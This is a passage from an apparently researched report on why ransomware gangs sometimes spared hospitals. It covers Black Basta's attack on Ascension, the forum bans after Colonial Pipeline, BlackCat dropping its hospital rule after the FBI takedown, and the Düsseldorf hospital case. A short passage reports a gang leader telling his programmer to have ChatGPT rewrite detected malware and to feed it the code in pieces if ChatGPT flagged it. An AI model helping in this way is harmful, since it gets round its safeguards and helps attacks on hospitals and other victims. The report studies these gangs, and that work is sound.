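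Profit may not have been the only motive. The Alliance for Securing Democracy mentions speculation among security professionals that the attacks were revenge for an operation in which Microsoft took more than 90% of TrickBot's servers offline. Target expected panic, which is consistent with revenge but also with profit, since frightened hospitals may pay faster.

These attacks are hard to reconcile with reshaev's ban. Gray and colleagues do not date his exchange with pin, so the ban may have come after the October attacks. Either way, it did not bind the people who chose Conti's victims. Conti attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, and in early 2022 it claimed to have hacked a cancer testing laboratory and a spinal surgery centre. An outage is more dangerous at a spinal surgery centre than at a sports clinic.

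### The Ascension attack, day by day

In May 2024 Black Basta attacked Ascension, a Catholic healthcare company in the United States. The attack disrupted 142 hospitals in 19 states and Washington, DC, according to Barracuda's *Black Basta's rapid collapse* (2025). GG, the gang's leader, and Tinker had both worked for Conti and remembered its collapse.

The attack may have begun six months earlier. According to a reconstruction from the messages in eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*, a member found an exposed way into a hospital linked to Ascension in November 2023. Someone asked GG whether it bothered him that the target was a church. He answered "No", and the gang then mapped several hundred connected networks.

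On May 8, Ascension announced that a cybersecurity incident had forced it to use its procedures for working without computers. A nurse posted on Reddit that on the first day, staff switched to paper records, several departments closed and ambulances took patients elsewhere. The nurse had needed six hours to move a patient to comfort care and get orders for morphine, and wrote, "I'm scared for my patients and my license."

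On May 9, Tinker asked to handle the negotiation and proposed that the gang unlock Ascension's systems for free but demand a ransom for the stolen data. SecurityWeek infers that he had about $100 million in mind. By Barracuda's count, Black Basta had extorted $107 million from all its victims combined up to that month.

Tinker wanted to give away the key to keep the attack from becoming political. A week earlier, another gang, BlackSuit, had attacked the blood-plasma company Octapharma, and someone had called that attack "hostile actions by Russia". He warned that the Americans might retaliate by knocking out Black Basta's systems, and that they might also impose sanctions, which would make it illegal for victims to pay. Sanctions had cut off Conti's income, and the gang did not want to repeat the hardship of 2022.

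He also told the others about the Reddit post, and the mood seems to have changed after this. A member called NN asked whether he could hand over the decryption as soon as Ascension requested it. GG wrote that "100% of the FBI and CISA are obliged to get involved" (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency) and expected the software to end up in the trash. Tinker feared that if a patient died, the authorities would classify the attack as terrorism. He recalled that Russia itself had acted against ransomware gangs after the attack on Colonial Pipeline. He also wrote that he did not want to "go to hell if a child with a heart defect dies".

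By May 12, the FBI, CISA and the US health department had published a joint alert about Black Basta. Dissent (2024), in *CISA Advisory*, thought the attack on Ascension had probably prompted its release that week.

On May 13, GG posted the gang's correspondence with Ascension's side, probably a hired negotiator. In it, the gang provided a decryptor and then offered proof that it had deleted the stolen data. BushidoToken, the researcher whose analysis SecurityWeek relies on, concludes that Ascension apparently paid nothing.

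Around this time GG also told a programmer called n3auxaxl in private that the gang had "accidentally hit healthcare." He said he had given Ascension the decryptor for free the day before because he did not want people to suffer. "We're pentesters, not murderers," he wrote. He asked how he was supposed to live with himself if children or cancer patients suffered, and said no money was worth it. He had just held a meeting in the office and ordered new SIM cards and servers.

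In the same conversation, GG asked the programmer to write new ransomware based on Conti's code and to tell nobody. He offered 5% of each payout and a $100,000 bonus. In another chat, he told other members that Black Basta would keep working for now, but that they needed a new brand or the authorities would catch them.

Trellix reads the chats as showing a different ending, in which the gang had failed to encrypt Ascension's data properly and the key it provided worked poorly. The gang still planned to demand money for the patient data but then put the case on hold. If this is right, Black Basta lost little income by giving the key away, since it could hardly have sold such a key. The two accounts also disagree about whether the gang willingly gave up the larger payment, the ransom for the data.

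The free key did not quickly end the harm. Halcyon's *Ransomware Attack on Healthcare Giant Ascension Affects 5.6 Million Individuals* (2024) reports that Ascension did not restore most services until mid-June and that the breach affected about 5.6 million people. In Wichita, intensive-care nurse Lisa Watson nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong medicine because she could not scan it as usual. She told a reporter that the patient would probably have died if she had not noticed the mistake, according to The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care*.

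### Which motive came first

| Member | What he wrote about Ascension, in summary | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Unlock the systems for free so that the attack does not become political | Fear |
| Tinker | Demand a ransom for the data anyway | Commercial |
| Tinker | Sanctions would prevent victims from paying | Fear and commercial |
| NN | Asks to hand over the decryption on request | Unclear |
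| GG | The FBI and CISA will have to act against the gang | Fear |
| Tinker | The authorities would treat a death as terrorism | Fear |
| Tinker | Does not want to go to hell if a child dies | Moral |
| GG | Could not live with the suffering of children or cancer patients | Moral |
| GG | The gang needs a new brand | Fear and commercial |

Unless Tinker was being sarcastic, his remark about hell shows that he thought causing a child's death would be wrong. The remark could also express fear of punishment, but a believer expects to go to hell only for doing wrong, and Tinker had already dealt with the earthly punishments in the same discussion.

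His moral concern was probably not the reason Ascension's computers were unlocked, since he had already proposed giving away the key for political reasons and planned to earn a fortune from the data. Conscience could better explain why the gang deleted the data without payment, if it did. But fear would explain that equally well, because a gang that expected sanctions and an FBI operation had reason to end the affair quickly.

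GG's message to the programmer is the strongest moral statement in the chats about Ascension. It was private, and he claimed to have acted on it. But he was about to ask the programmer for a large and secret favour, and may have wanted to look like a decent man to work for. His claim that the gang hit healthcare by accident is also doubtful, because if eSentire has traced the attack correctly, he had known for six months that the target was a hospital.

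Another healthcare victim does not seem to have caused the panic among Black Basta's members that Ascension did. In a negotiation that eSentire quotes without naming the victim, the gang acknowledged that its attack had diverted ambulances and cancelled surgery. It wrote, "Our goal was data, which you did not protect", and insisted on payment. The difference between the two reactions fits deterrence better than the moral explanation, because diverting an ambulance puts the patient in as much danger whether or not CNN reports the attack.

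The gang also spared some targets for purely commercial reasons. In March 2024, a member who seems to have had access to a French pharmacy shared its business profile, and GG rejected the target because "France doesn't pay". Someone who knew only that Black Basta had left the pharmacy alone might have thought the gang had moral objections to attacking healthcare.

Members also told each other to avoid companies with larger revenues and companies that had recently lost a lot of money, The Record found. Avoiding companies that had lost money makes commercial sense, but members gave no reason in the chats for avoiding those with larger revenues, which may have better security or attract more police attention. A script in the chats also contained a list of victims for the software to skip. The script's author would have had to choose them in advance, so something like the nurse's post could not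 change which victims the software skipped.

The gang feared the Russian authorities as well as the Americans. Two months before the Ascension attack, Tinker had warned GG that the FSB was asking about an attack on a "friendly country". GG insisted that the gang did not attack such countries, though it might sometimes probe China's networks without encrypting anything. Tinker said that if the gang had attacked a friendly country, he would not be talking to GG about it. Neither of them mentioned hell or suffering in this conversation.

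### Whether the members were excusing themselves

Neutralisation theory, which Connolly and colleagues applied to interviews with alleged ransomware criminals, comes from the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza. In 1957 they described five kinds of excuse:

- Denial of responsibility: it was an accident, or I had no choice.
- Denial of injury: nobody really got hurt.
- Denial of the victim: they deserved it.
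- Condemnation of the condemners: the people who blame me are worse.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: I did it for my friends.

The first three appear in the chats. GG called the attack on Ascension an accident. Pin pointed out that the sports clinic had no resuscitation unit, so nobody would die, and that it had insurance, so the insurer would pay. Black Basta blamed its unnamed healthcare victim for failing to protect its data. The word "pentesters" is also a kind of excuse, because real penetration testers have their clients' permission.

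Hostility to America may have made some Conti members feel that certain victims deserved to be attacked. Crystal Blockchain's *The Conti Leaks Part Two* (2022) reports that Conti's members showed strong anti-American sentiment and that 76 of the 89 companies in the logs were based in the United States. That proportion alone is weak evidence of hatred, since the United States has many rich companies.

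An excuse is evidence of a conscience only if the speaker needs it to justify his actions to himself. Black Basta's script for phoning victims introduced the gang as "business people just like you", described the decryptor as part of its "recovery services" and promised a security report. The gang used this language to get paid, and someone who felt no guilt could have written it. Pin also had a practical reason for his excuse, because he was trying to justify a target to a manager. GG's message is more plausible evidence of a conscience, because he had little to gain, beyond a programmer's good opinion, from telling the programmer that he could not live with the suffering of children.

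Neutralisation theory is also easy to fit to almost anything after the fact, because excuses can be read as signs of a troubled conscience, and a lack of excuses may mean the offender has silenced his. A better test would be whether offenders become more reluctant when an excuse becomes hard to believe. A member who tells himself that nobody gets hurt should be more reluctant after reading about a dying patient who waited hours for morphine.

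Something similar happened with Ascension. After Tinker brought up the Reddit post, NN wanted to release the decryption immediately. But the press coverage and the prospect of an FBI investigation came within the same few days, so the effect of the post can't be separated from theirs. In the negotiation with the unnamed victim, the gang also knew about the ambulances and the cancelled operations, but it kept to its excuse and still demanded money.

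The theory fits target worst. He looked forward to the panic, and did not claim that the clinics would be fine or that the attack was an accident. Counting his curse as a denial of the victim would make any insult an excuse. Neutralisation may describe GG and perhaps pin, but target's message shows no sign that he had any guilt to neutralise.

### Why leaks and quarrels need people

This evidence exists because the gangs employed people who had to talk to each other. Pin had to defend his target to reshaev, and NN had to ask before he could release a key. Tinker read what a nurse had written and passed it on. These conversations did not always lead to restraint, but each gave somebody a chance to object.

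Members are also a danger to the gang. In August 2021, months before the main Conti leak, a disgruntled affiliate called m1Geelka published the gang's training materials. The Record reports that the complaint was about pay. GG hid his plan for new ransomware from NN and from his own chief programmer, both of whom worked closely with him. Outsiders can sometimes get in too. Check Point Research describes a job applicant who hacked Conti's Jabber server to speak to its boss, Stern. But a hacker can leak a gang's motives only if its members have written them down.

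None of the leakers gave attacks on hospitals as a reason for leaking. ContiLeaks was angry about the invasion of Ukraine, m1Geelka about money, and ExploitWhispers about attacks on Russian banks. If many people in these gangs had qualms about harming patients, those qualms do not seem to have been strong enough to make anyone expose the gangs.

Stern had thought about how to keep employees who might object. In one conversation, he explained that a programmer might work on a single module without understanding the whole project. When the programmer realised what it was for, Conti offered him a raise. By then nothing bad had happened to him, so he no longer worried much about getting caught. Only moral objections gave him a reason to go to the trouble of leaving, and Stern implied that most programmers stayed.

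Black Basta used a similar method on software. When antivirus programs began to detect some of its tools, GG told his programmer to have ChatGPT rewrite them in another programming language, and to paste the code in a piece at a time if ChatGPT flagged it as malware.

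## How gangs behaved under police pressure after Colonial Pipeline and the BlackCat takedown

Police pressure on ransomware gangs suddenly increased in May 2021, after an attack shut down a major US fuel pipeline, and again in December 2023, when the FBI broke into the BlackCat gang's network. Several gangs tightened their rules after the pipeline attack, but BlackCat responded to the FBI by dropping almost all of its rules.

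Social scientists call events like these natural experiments because they change people's circumstances without a researcher arranging it. They are cruder than experiments in which researchers warn some intruders and not others, since every gang heard about both events and much else was changing at the same time.

### The attack on Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, ransomware from the DarkSide service hit Colonial Pipeline, whose 5,500 miles of pipe supply about 45% of the fuel on the US East Coast. The pipeline stopped because Colonial took some of its systems offline to contain the attack. CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* suggests that an inexperienced affiliate had not researched Colonial's business.

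Krebs on Security (2021) reported that DarkSide already barred affiliates from attacking healthcare, funeral services, education, the public sector and non-profits. Fuel companies do not seem to have been on the list.

Colonial paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, the day after the attack. On May 10 DarkSide announced on its leak site that it was "apolitical" and that its goal was to make money, "not creating problems for society". It said it would now check each company its partners wanted to encrypt, "to avoid social consequences in the future". It may have meant fuel shortages or the trouble they bring to a gang.

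*Dark website of group that hacked Colonial Pipeline is no longer accessible* (Mehrotra, 2021) reports that DarkSide's site still posted what looked like three new victims as late as May 12. This doesn't prove that DarkSide broke its promise, because gangs usually list a victim some time after the attack.

On May 13 DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost its blog and its payment server, and that someone had moved the money to an unknown address. Its hosting company would say only that it had acted "at the request of law enforcement agencies". It is unclear whether this was true. In *What To Do Against Ransomware*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues leave open the possibility that DarkSide took its own site down so that it could return under another name. Blaming the police would also have given DarkSide an excuse to keep its affiliates' money.

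The Americans recovered part of the ransom. On June 7, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, they seized 63.7 of the bitcoins from an address whose private key the FBI had obtained. That was 85% of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of Bitcoin had fallen.

### Why the forums banned ransomware

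The attack also alarmed the people who ran Russian-language crime forums. On the evening of May 13, the forum XSS banned ransomware affiliate programs and the sale or rental of ransomware. REvil, LockBit, Babuk and Netwalker had recruited on XSS, according to Flashpoint's *DarkSide Ransomware Group Faces XSS Ban, Servers Seized* (2021).

Cyble's *Popular Hacking Forum, XSS, Says NO to Ransomware and Lockers* (2021) translates the XSS administrator's explanation for banning ransomware. He found most ransomware technically dull and thought a forum for learning should not be a marketplace. He complained that newcomers read about millions of dollars in the news, downloaded code and encrypted everything they could without learning anything. He also said that ransomware attracted too much publicity, that Vladimir Putin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, was having to make excuses to Russia's overseas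 "friends", and that the word itself had become "dangerous and toxic".

The administrator did not mention drivers without fuel or any other victim. He could have complained about dull software and lazy beginners in any month, but his remark about Peskov explains why he acted six days after the attack on Colonial. An administrator in or near Russia risks little from American courts but a great deal by embarrassing the Kremlin.

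The forums Exploit and RaidForums announced similar bans the next day and blamed media attention. Exploit's statement suggested that other criminal business could carry on as before.

REvil's spokesman posted new rules on Exploit that barred affiliates from attacking healthcare, education or the government of any country. Affiliates also had to get each target approved in advance by sending REvil a description, the company's website and its ZoomInfo profile. Another service, Avaddon, adopted nearly the same rules "due to the current situation" in the United States. Advance approval takes more effort than a list of forbidden sectors because somebody has to read every request. If the gangs enforced the approval rule, it is better evidence that they were afraid than a press release would be.

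The published list of off-limits targets did not keep REvil out of trouble. Sophos' *BlackMatter ransomware emerges from the shadow of DarkSide* recounts that the gang attacked the software company Kaseya that summer and then disappeared. The list did not protect Kaseya, which was not a hospital, school or government, but the attack brought the sort of attention the gang had been trying to avoid.

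The pressure did not frighten everyone. Babuk's operators compared the gangs that changed their policies to rats leaving a ship. CrowdStrike saw fewer advertisements from access brokers after the bans, but one broker in Brazil kept offering access to a European oil and gas company.

The bans have lasted surprisingly well, but they moved the ransomware trade elsewhere without stopping it. XSS's ban protected the forum but did very little for ransomware victims. A new forum called RAMP opened in 2021 and became a hub for ransomware gangs until the FBI seized it on January 28, 2026. Some users then asked XSS to reconsider its ban, and its administrators refused, according to Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026). But LockBit and The Gentlemen already had accounts on another forum, Rehub, and DragonForce joined it the day RAMP went offline.

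### BlackMatter and the farm cooperative

A new service called BlackMatter appeared in late July 2021, and its operators claimed it combined the best features of DarkSide, REvil and LockBit. Its representative said the gang knew DarkSide's team but was a separate group. Meurs and colleagues nevertheless record that DarkSide rebranded as BlackMatter, BlackCat or both.

BlackMatter's representative said DarkSide and REvil had quit largely because of "fear of the United States and its planning of offensive cyber operations", according to Computer Weekly's *BlackMatter goes on the record about DarkSide and REvil links*. BlackMatter promised free decryption to any organisation it hit in an exempt sector.

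| Service | Healthcare | Education | Oil and gas | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSide, before Colonial | Off limits | Off limits | Not mentioned | Off limits |
| REvil, May 2021 | Off limits | Off limits | Only with approval | Off limits |
| BlackMatter, July 2021 | Hospitals off limits | Not mentioned | Off limits | Off limits |
| BlackCat, from December 2023 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed outside the CIS |

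BlackMatter also exempted the defence industry, non-profits, power plants and water treatment. Its list added pipelines and refineries to DarkSide's and dropped schools and funeral services. These changes reflected the pipeline attack that had ruined DarkSide in May, not any change in how vulnerable schoolchildren were. According to HHS's *Demystifying BlackMatter*, the group said that encrypting critical infrastructure would "attract unwanted attention to us".

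In the summer of 2021 President Biden told Putin that hackers based in Russia should keep away from 16 critical sectors of the American economy. Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, suggested that BlackMatter's exemptions might show that the warning had worked. Rapid7's *Ransomware* (2021) says this is possible, but that the gang could also have learned from what happened to DarkSide. BlackMatter's exemptions left out at least one important sector on Biden's list, food and agriculture.

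In September BlackMatter attacked NEW Cooperative, an Iowa grain cooperative, and demanded $5.9 million. The cooperative's negotiator pointed to the gang's rule against attacking critical infrastructure. According to ITPro's *BlackMatter demands $5.9 million ransom from Iowa farm cooperative*, the negotiator said that about 40% of grain production ran on the cooperative's software, that the feeding schedules of 11 million animals depended on it, and that CISA would want answers within 12 hours.

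BlackMatter was unmoved and replied that critical companies were those that met "the vital needs of a person, and you earn money", in the version of the chat quoted in *The group BlackMatter demanded $5.9 million to unlock New Cooperative Inc.'s data*. This is a poor argument, since oil companies also earn money and BlackMatter exempted them. Insurance Journal's *Russia-Linked Ransomware Group Hits Iowa Grain Cooperative, Violating Biden Warning* (2021) reports a better argument that BlackMatter gave Bloomberg News, that the cooperative produced too little to count as critical and worked in only one state. The gang also claimed to have spared dozens of companies that were "really critical", which nobody outside the gang can check.

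BlackMatter may have sincerely believed that a few weeks of paper tickets at grain elevators would hurt nobody, but with $5.9 million at stake, it was not an impartial judge. The cooperative's threat to involve CISA didn't persuade the gang to back down either, perhaps because it thought Washington would not retaliate over one Iowa cooperative. Iowa lawmakers did cite the attack a month later in a letter to the Homeland Security secretary, published by the U.S. Senate (2021).

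The American list may also have been too long to work as a threat. In a count of publicly disclosed attacks in 2021 cited by Rapid7, the nine most affected industries all fell within the list's 16 sectors. A gang that obeyed the list would have had to give up much of its American business. If the US government wasn't prepared to respond to every violation, gangs had to guess which ones would bring a response.

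### Whether gangs moved to smaller victims

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, publishes quarterly figures that could show whether gangs chose different victims after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The payment figures for the second quarter of 2021 come from The HIPAA Journal's *The Average Ransomware Payment Fell by 38% in Q2, 2021*, which also uses Coveware's data.

| 2021 | April–June | July–September | October–December |
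|---|---|---|---|
| Victims with 101–1,000 employees | 38% | 44% | Not given |
| Victims with 1,000–10,000 employees | Not given | 8% | 14% |
| Median payment | $47,008 | $71,674 | $117,116 |
| Average payment | $136,576 | $139,739 | $322,168 |

Coveware's *Ransomware attackers down shift to ‘Mid-Game’ hunting in Q3 2021* (2021) argues that affiliates were giving up the largest ransoms to avoid provoking a government. The average and median size of victims both fell that quarter. Coveware's *Law enforcement pressure forces ransomware groups to refine tactics in Q4 2021* (2022) quotes a LockBit affiliate who had drawn this lesson from the pipeline attack. He said that going after a huge ransom could start a geopolitical conflict and get you caught, so it was better to "quietly receive stable small sums from mid-sized companies".

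The quotation is good evidence of one affiliate's motive, but the numbers are less convincing. The growth at the end of the year was among companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, while the median victim had about 133. Gangs also hadn't stopped attacking very large companies. Coveware reports that victims averaged 8,650 employees that quarter, although 96% had fewer than 10,000. For the average to be that high, the other 4% must have averaged well over 100,000.

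The summer rise in the median payment also looks less significant next to the previous quarter's 40% fall, which the HIPAA Journal attributes partly to fewer attacks by Ryuk and Clop. The rise brought the median most of the way back to its pre-Colonial level of roughly $78,000.

Gangs shifted somewhat towards mid-sized companies, but something other than police pressure could have caused this. Coveware itself mentions better security after the pipeline attack and stricter demands from insurers, either of which could have changed which companies were easy to attack.

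Affiliates who became more careful seem to have feared that one unlucky choice of victim would make them a target for a superpower. Their chance of arrest was low. Coveware found evidence of fewer than 20 arrests worldwide against roughly 25,000 significant attacks in 2020, or less than one arrest per thousand attacks. Black Basta's members were still citing Colonial three years later when they worried about Ascension.

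Criminals who want to avoid attacking systemically important companies have to recognise them, and Coveware had seen no sign that gangs could. The affiliate who attacked Colonial Pipeline probably had not meant to interrupt the East Coast's fuel supply.

### BlackCat lifts its limits on hospitals

BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, became the second most prolific ransomware service in the world in the 18 months before December 2023, according to the Justice Department. If DarkSide became BlackCat, some of the people who promised in 2021 to avoid "social consequences" may have been running it.

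An FBI agent posed as an affiliate to get into BlackCat's network. The HIPAA Journal's *Feds Sound Alarm as ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Group Targets Healthcare* reports that the FBI obtained around 900 pairs of encryption keys and used them to build a decryption tool. The FBI offered the tool to more than 500 victims, which saved them about $68 million in ransom demands. The Justice Department announced the operation on December 19 and seized several of the gang's websites.

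Within hours of the BlackCat takedown, a spokesperson for the gang said that it had taken its websites back. The gang removed all its limits on affiliates except the ban on attacking countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States: "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere." It also encouraged attacks on hospitals.

After the FBI seized its websites, BlackCat dropped its rule against attacking hospitals but kept its rule against attacking Russian companies. This is some of the clearest evidence about motive in the history of ransomware. A gang that spared hospitals out of pity would have had no reason to stop after the seizure, but one that spared them to keep the FBI away would have seen that the rule had failed. The gang still had a reason to spare Russian companies, because the Russian authorities had not moved against it and could still do so if it attacked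 those companies.

On February 27, 2024, the FBI, CISA and the US health department updated *#StopRansomware* (2023), their advisory on BlackCat. Healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data had leaked since mid-December, which the advisory calls "likely in response" to the administrator's post. The next day, BlackCat briefly listed Change Healthcare on its leak site and claimed to have stolen six terabytes of data, including some from Medicare and the pharmacy company CVS Caremark.

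### Other explanations for the rise in healthcare victims

The agencies' explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. CISA said when it announced the update that affiliates were "primarily targeting the healthcare sector". The advisory itself describes healthcare only as the most common sector among the 70 victims and doesn't give a number. If the other victims were spread over a dozen sectors, healthcare could have been the most common with only ten.

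Healthcare was already a common target across all gangs. Of the 12,250 leak-site listings that Meurs and colleagues studied, 378 were for victims in hospitals and healthcare, almost as many as for law firms (384) but fewer than for construction (662). A few extra victims could have moved healthcare to the top of BlackCat's short list.

BlackCat had also attacked healthcare before the takedown. The Justice Department's announcement listed health facilities among the gang's existing victims. McKeon's *DOJ Disrupts BlackCat Ransomware Variant, Offers Decryption Key to Victims* reports that the gang claimed an attack on Henry Schein, a healthcare supplier, in November 2023. ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* argues that gangs had never kept their promises about healthcare, but accepts that BlackCat's focus on it was fairly new.

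Meurs and colleagues found that victims in sectors that EU law treats as critical or important made up 50.5% of BlackCat's 687 listings before the takedown and 58.1% of its 64 listings afterward. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The category covers many sectors besides healthcare, including energy and transport, so a shift from power companies to hospitals might not show up in these percentages.

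A change in who paid could also have altered the mix of victims on the leak site. After the takedown, companies knew that the FBI might have a free decryption key, so some may have refused to pay. If hospitals became more likely to refuse than other victims, their share of the listings would have risen even if BlackCat attacked no more of them than before.

Even if affiliates did turn to hospitals, the administrator may have had other reasons for lifting the rule than restraint's failure to keep the gang safe. He threatened retaliation, so he may just have been angry. Arete, another security company, thinks the new rules were meant to project strength. They could also have been meant to persuade affiliates to stay after they learned that one of them was an FBI agent. Hospitals often pay, so he could offer affiliates something valuable by letting them attack hospitals, without giving up anything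 himself.

These motives are hard to separate, but none of them is moral. The administrator's post is therefore much better evidence of why the gang had the rule than the count of 70 victims is of the effect of lifting it. It is especially uncertain whether lifting the rule led to the Change Healthcare attack, since the old limits on attacking hospitals might not have protected a claims processor anyway.

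### What takedowns do to gangs

Meurs and colleagues combined leak-site data on 134 groups up to March 2024 with a list of arrests, sanctions, server seizures, frozen cryptocurrency and released decryptors. In 17 cases the group was still active when the authorities acted, and of these, eight carried on, seven stopped and two rebranded.

The study concludes that interventions have a significant effect, but its test only shows that the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero. It doesn't show whether more groups stopped after an intervention than would have stopped anyway. Ransomware brands often disappear without police action, and the study cites an estimate that the average strain lasted 70 days in 2022.

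BlackCat's victim counts before and after the takedown can also mislead, because they cover periods of very different lengths. The 687 earlier victims accumulated over at least 20 months, since the FBI had already issued a warning about the gang in April 2022. That is at most about 34 a month. After the takedown, the gang listed 64 victims in about eleven weeks, or roughly 25 a month. The takedown may have slowed BlackCat, but by about a quarter at most, rather than the 90% drop in the totals.

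A better comparison comes from *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025), which followed the leak sites of 176 groups up to March 2025. It used a survival model, which estimates how much an event changes the risk that a site shuts down at any given time. Police action and internal quarrels each shortened the life of leak sites, and the two together had the strongest effect. Highly visible groups also attracted police attention earlier, so gangs have reason to worry about publicity.

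The best-measured takedown is Operation Cronos, in which police from several countries seized 34 of LockBit's servers in February 2024. In May, authorities named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the gang's administrator and sanctioned him. Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0’s Extortion Lifecycle*, checked the gang's leak site every six hours for 532 days. LockBit was back online within five days of the takedown. But new listings fell after further arrests that October, and victims who seem to have paid now waited until the last few days before the deadline.

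LockBit's income seems to have suffered more than its website. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues) compares police figures from before the operation with the gang's leaked records from after it. The share of compromised victims who paid was 54% in the first and 11.5% in the second. The size of the drop is uncertain because these are different kinds of records, and part of it may come from a change in the affiliates. By December 2024, LockBit was offering access to its panel to anyone who paid $777, and promised that signing up took five minutes.

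An operator desperate enough for affiliates to make that offer can't be selective about who they are or what they attack. Affiliates encrypted the two Russian government bodies' systems under this looser arrangement, although Castaño and colleagues conclude from the chats that LockBit did not want to interfere with Russian victims. A takedown can weaken a gang's control over its members even when its leader's aims stay the same.

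LockBit may also have acted out of spite. Before Cronos, it had put prices on the stolen data of 83 victims. It later relisted six of those victims without a price, and Pa Pa and colleagues suspect that it had switched from selling the data to punishing the victims. However, LockBit was also reposting old material to look busy, so it may have left out the prices through carelessness.

Unlike BlackCat, LockBit kept its rule on hospitals for more than a year after the Cronos takedown. Police action doesn't automatically end a gang's rules, and BlackCat's immediate reversal may be unusual.

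Takedowns have broken up large gangs without clearly reducing the number of attacks. SC Media reported that after the 2024 operations, more groups listed roughly the same total number of victims. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* counted 93 new ransomware variants in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before. Listings on leak sites rose by 44%, while ransom payments stayed flat at about $850 million. These trends are good for victims who refuse to pay but less good for restraint, because a new gang has no valuable brand to protect.

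### Having something left to lose

A threat restrains a gang only if the gang expects to do better by holding back than by carrying on. In May 2021 REvil and Avaddon still had their servers, affiliates and names, and had just watched DarkSide lose all three. Tighter rules might have saved them from the same fate. By the time BlackCat's administrator wrote his post, the FBI had taken the keys and broken the affiliates' trust, and sparing hospitals would not have restored either.

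He still had something to lose, since he was free and the US government was offering rewards for information about his gang. But he probably expected the Americans to pursue him whether or not his affiliates attacked hospitals. If so, the rule against attacking them was costing him money without making him any safer.

He may have been right about the Americans. Meurs and colleagues also tested which groups were most likely to face an intervention. Groups that had many victims or attacked many large companies were more likely to face one, but groups that attacked many victims in critical or important sectors were not. The sample is small and the category of critical sectors is very broad, so this does not show that police ignore attacks on hospitals. It does suggest that a gang trying to avoid the police would do better to stay small than to leave hospitals alone, which is roughly the lesson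 the LockBit affiliate took from Colonial.

Takedowns can still be worthwhile. The one against BlackCat gave hundreds of victims a way to restore their files, and shutting down a gang ends its attacks on hospitals. But a takedown that leaves a gang able to carry on can remove its main reason for holding back. Police could reduce this risk by first targeting the gangs that attack hospitals and making the reason clear.

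Russia's threat has worked better because gangs that leave Russian targets alone can mostly expect the state to leave them alone. That protection is not completely reliable. In January 2022 the FSB arrested alleged members of REvil, and Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that Moscow now protects the gangs it finds useful and sacrifices those it can spare. Even so, the major services seem to have kept the CIS exclusion so far, perhaps because a gang that attacked Russia would lose whatever protection it still had.

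## Cases in which attackers handed back the key or withdrew a threat

Attackers sometimes relent after the damage is done, as Black Basta did when it sent Ascension a free decryptor in 2024. Outsiders rarely see the private argument behind such a decision, but they can see what the attackers gave up, what they kept, and whether they acted before or after the attack became news.

The moral explanation predicts that attackers will back down when they learn of the danger. The deterrence explanation predicts that they will back down when the police or the press take notice. The commercial explanation predicts that they will hand back a key or withdraw a threat only when they can no longer make money from it.

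### Düsseldorf University Hospital, 2020

On September 10, 2020, attackers used DoppelPaymer ransomware to encrypt 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. They got in through a flaw in Citrix remote-access software that had had a fix since January. Teichmann (2025) notes in *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* that the attackers addressed the ransom demand to Heinrich Heine University, which the hospital is part of, so they probably thought they had encrypted the university's servers.

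Fortune (2020) reported that police contacted the attackers and persuaded them to send the key. The attackers dropped the ransom demand and then could no longer be reached, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the security company Bitdefender. There is no sign that they tried to sell stolen data afterwards.

Even so, the hospital's emergency department stayed closed for 13 days, until September 23. Teichmann estimates that the hospital treated about half its usual number of patients in that time and postponed around a hundred operations.

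On the night of September 11, an ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm had to go to Wuppertal instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died soon afterwards. Prosecutors opened an investigation into negligent homicide, and newspapers around the world reported her death as the first from a cyberattack. But Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, concluded that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" and that her medical condition was the only cause of death. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, pointed out that Microsoft was still citing the death as an example that November. Teichmann says more cautiously that prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove causation with enough certainty. In both accounts, the attackers were not held legally responsible for her death, but they could not have known that would be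 the outcome when they sent the key.

It is unclear whether the attackers handed over the key before the attack became public. *Cybersecurity in hospitals*, a German journal article, puts the handover after the hospital announced the attack. The hospital confirmed the hack in a press release on September 17, but *Düsseldorf*, an article about the announcement on the local news site Ddorf-Aktuell, already mentioned the handover. The attackers therefore probably handed over the key before the announcement, or at most a few hours after it. However, people in the city already knew that the hospital's computers were down, and rumours of a hack had spread quickly.

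Teichmann takes the handover as a sign that even cybercriminals felt a moral limit. Of the reversals, this one best supports the moral explanation. The police had appealed to the attackers by describing the danger to patients, and the attackers gave up the whole ransom, apparently before the woman's death became international news. The handover also matched what DoppelPaymer had told BleepingComputer that March, that it would decrypt a hospital for free if it hit one by mistake.

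The appeal came from the police, but ransomware gangs know that many victims call the police and don't usually give up for that reason, so learning that the victim was a hospital must have made a difference. The attackers may have cared that patients might die, or feared that a death could turn an extortion case into a homicide case. They also may not have given up much money. Teichmann cites surveys suggesting that about 20% of healthcare organisations pay, far below the 80 to 90% that the LockBit affiliate Aleks claimed for hospitals.

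Handing over the key did not protect the attackers from the police, if that was their aim. German and Ukrainian police later moved against suspected members of the DoppelPaymer group, and OCCRP's *German, Ukrainian Police Take Down Cybercrime Group* lists the hospital among more than 600 victims.

### Ireland's Health Service Executive, 2021

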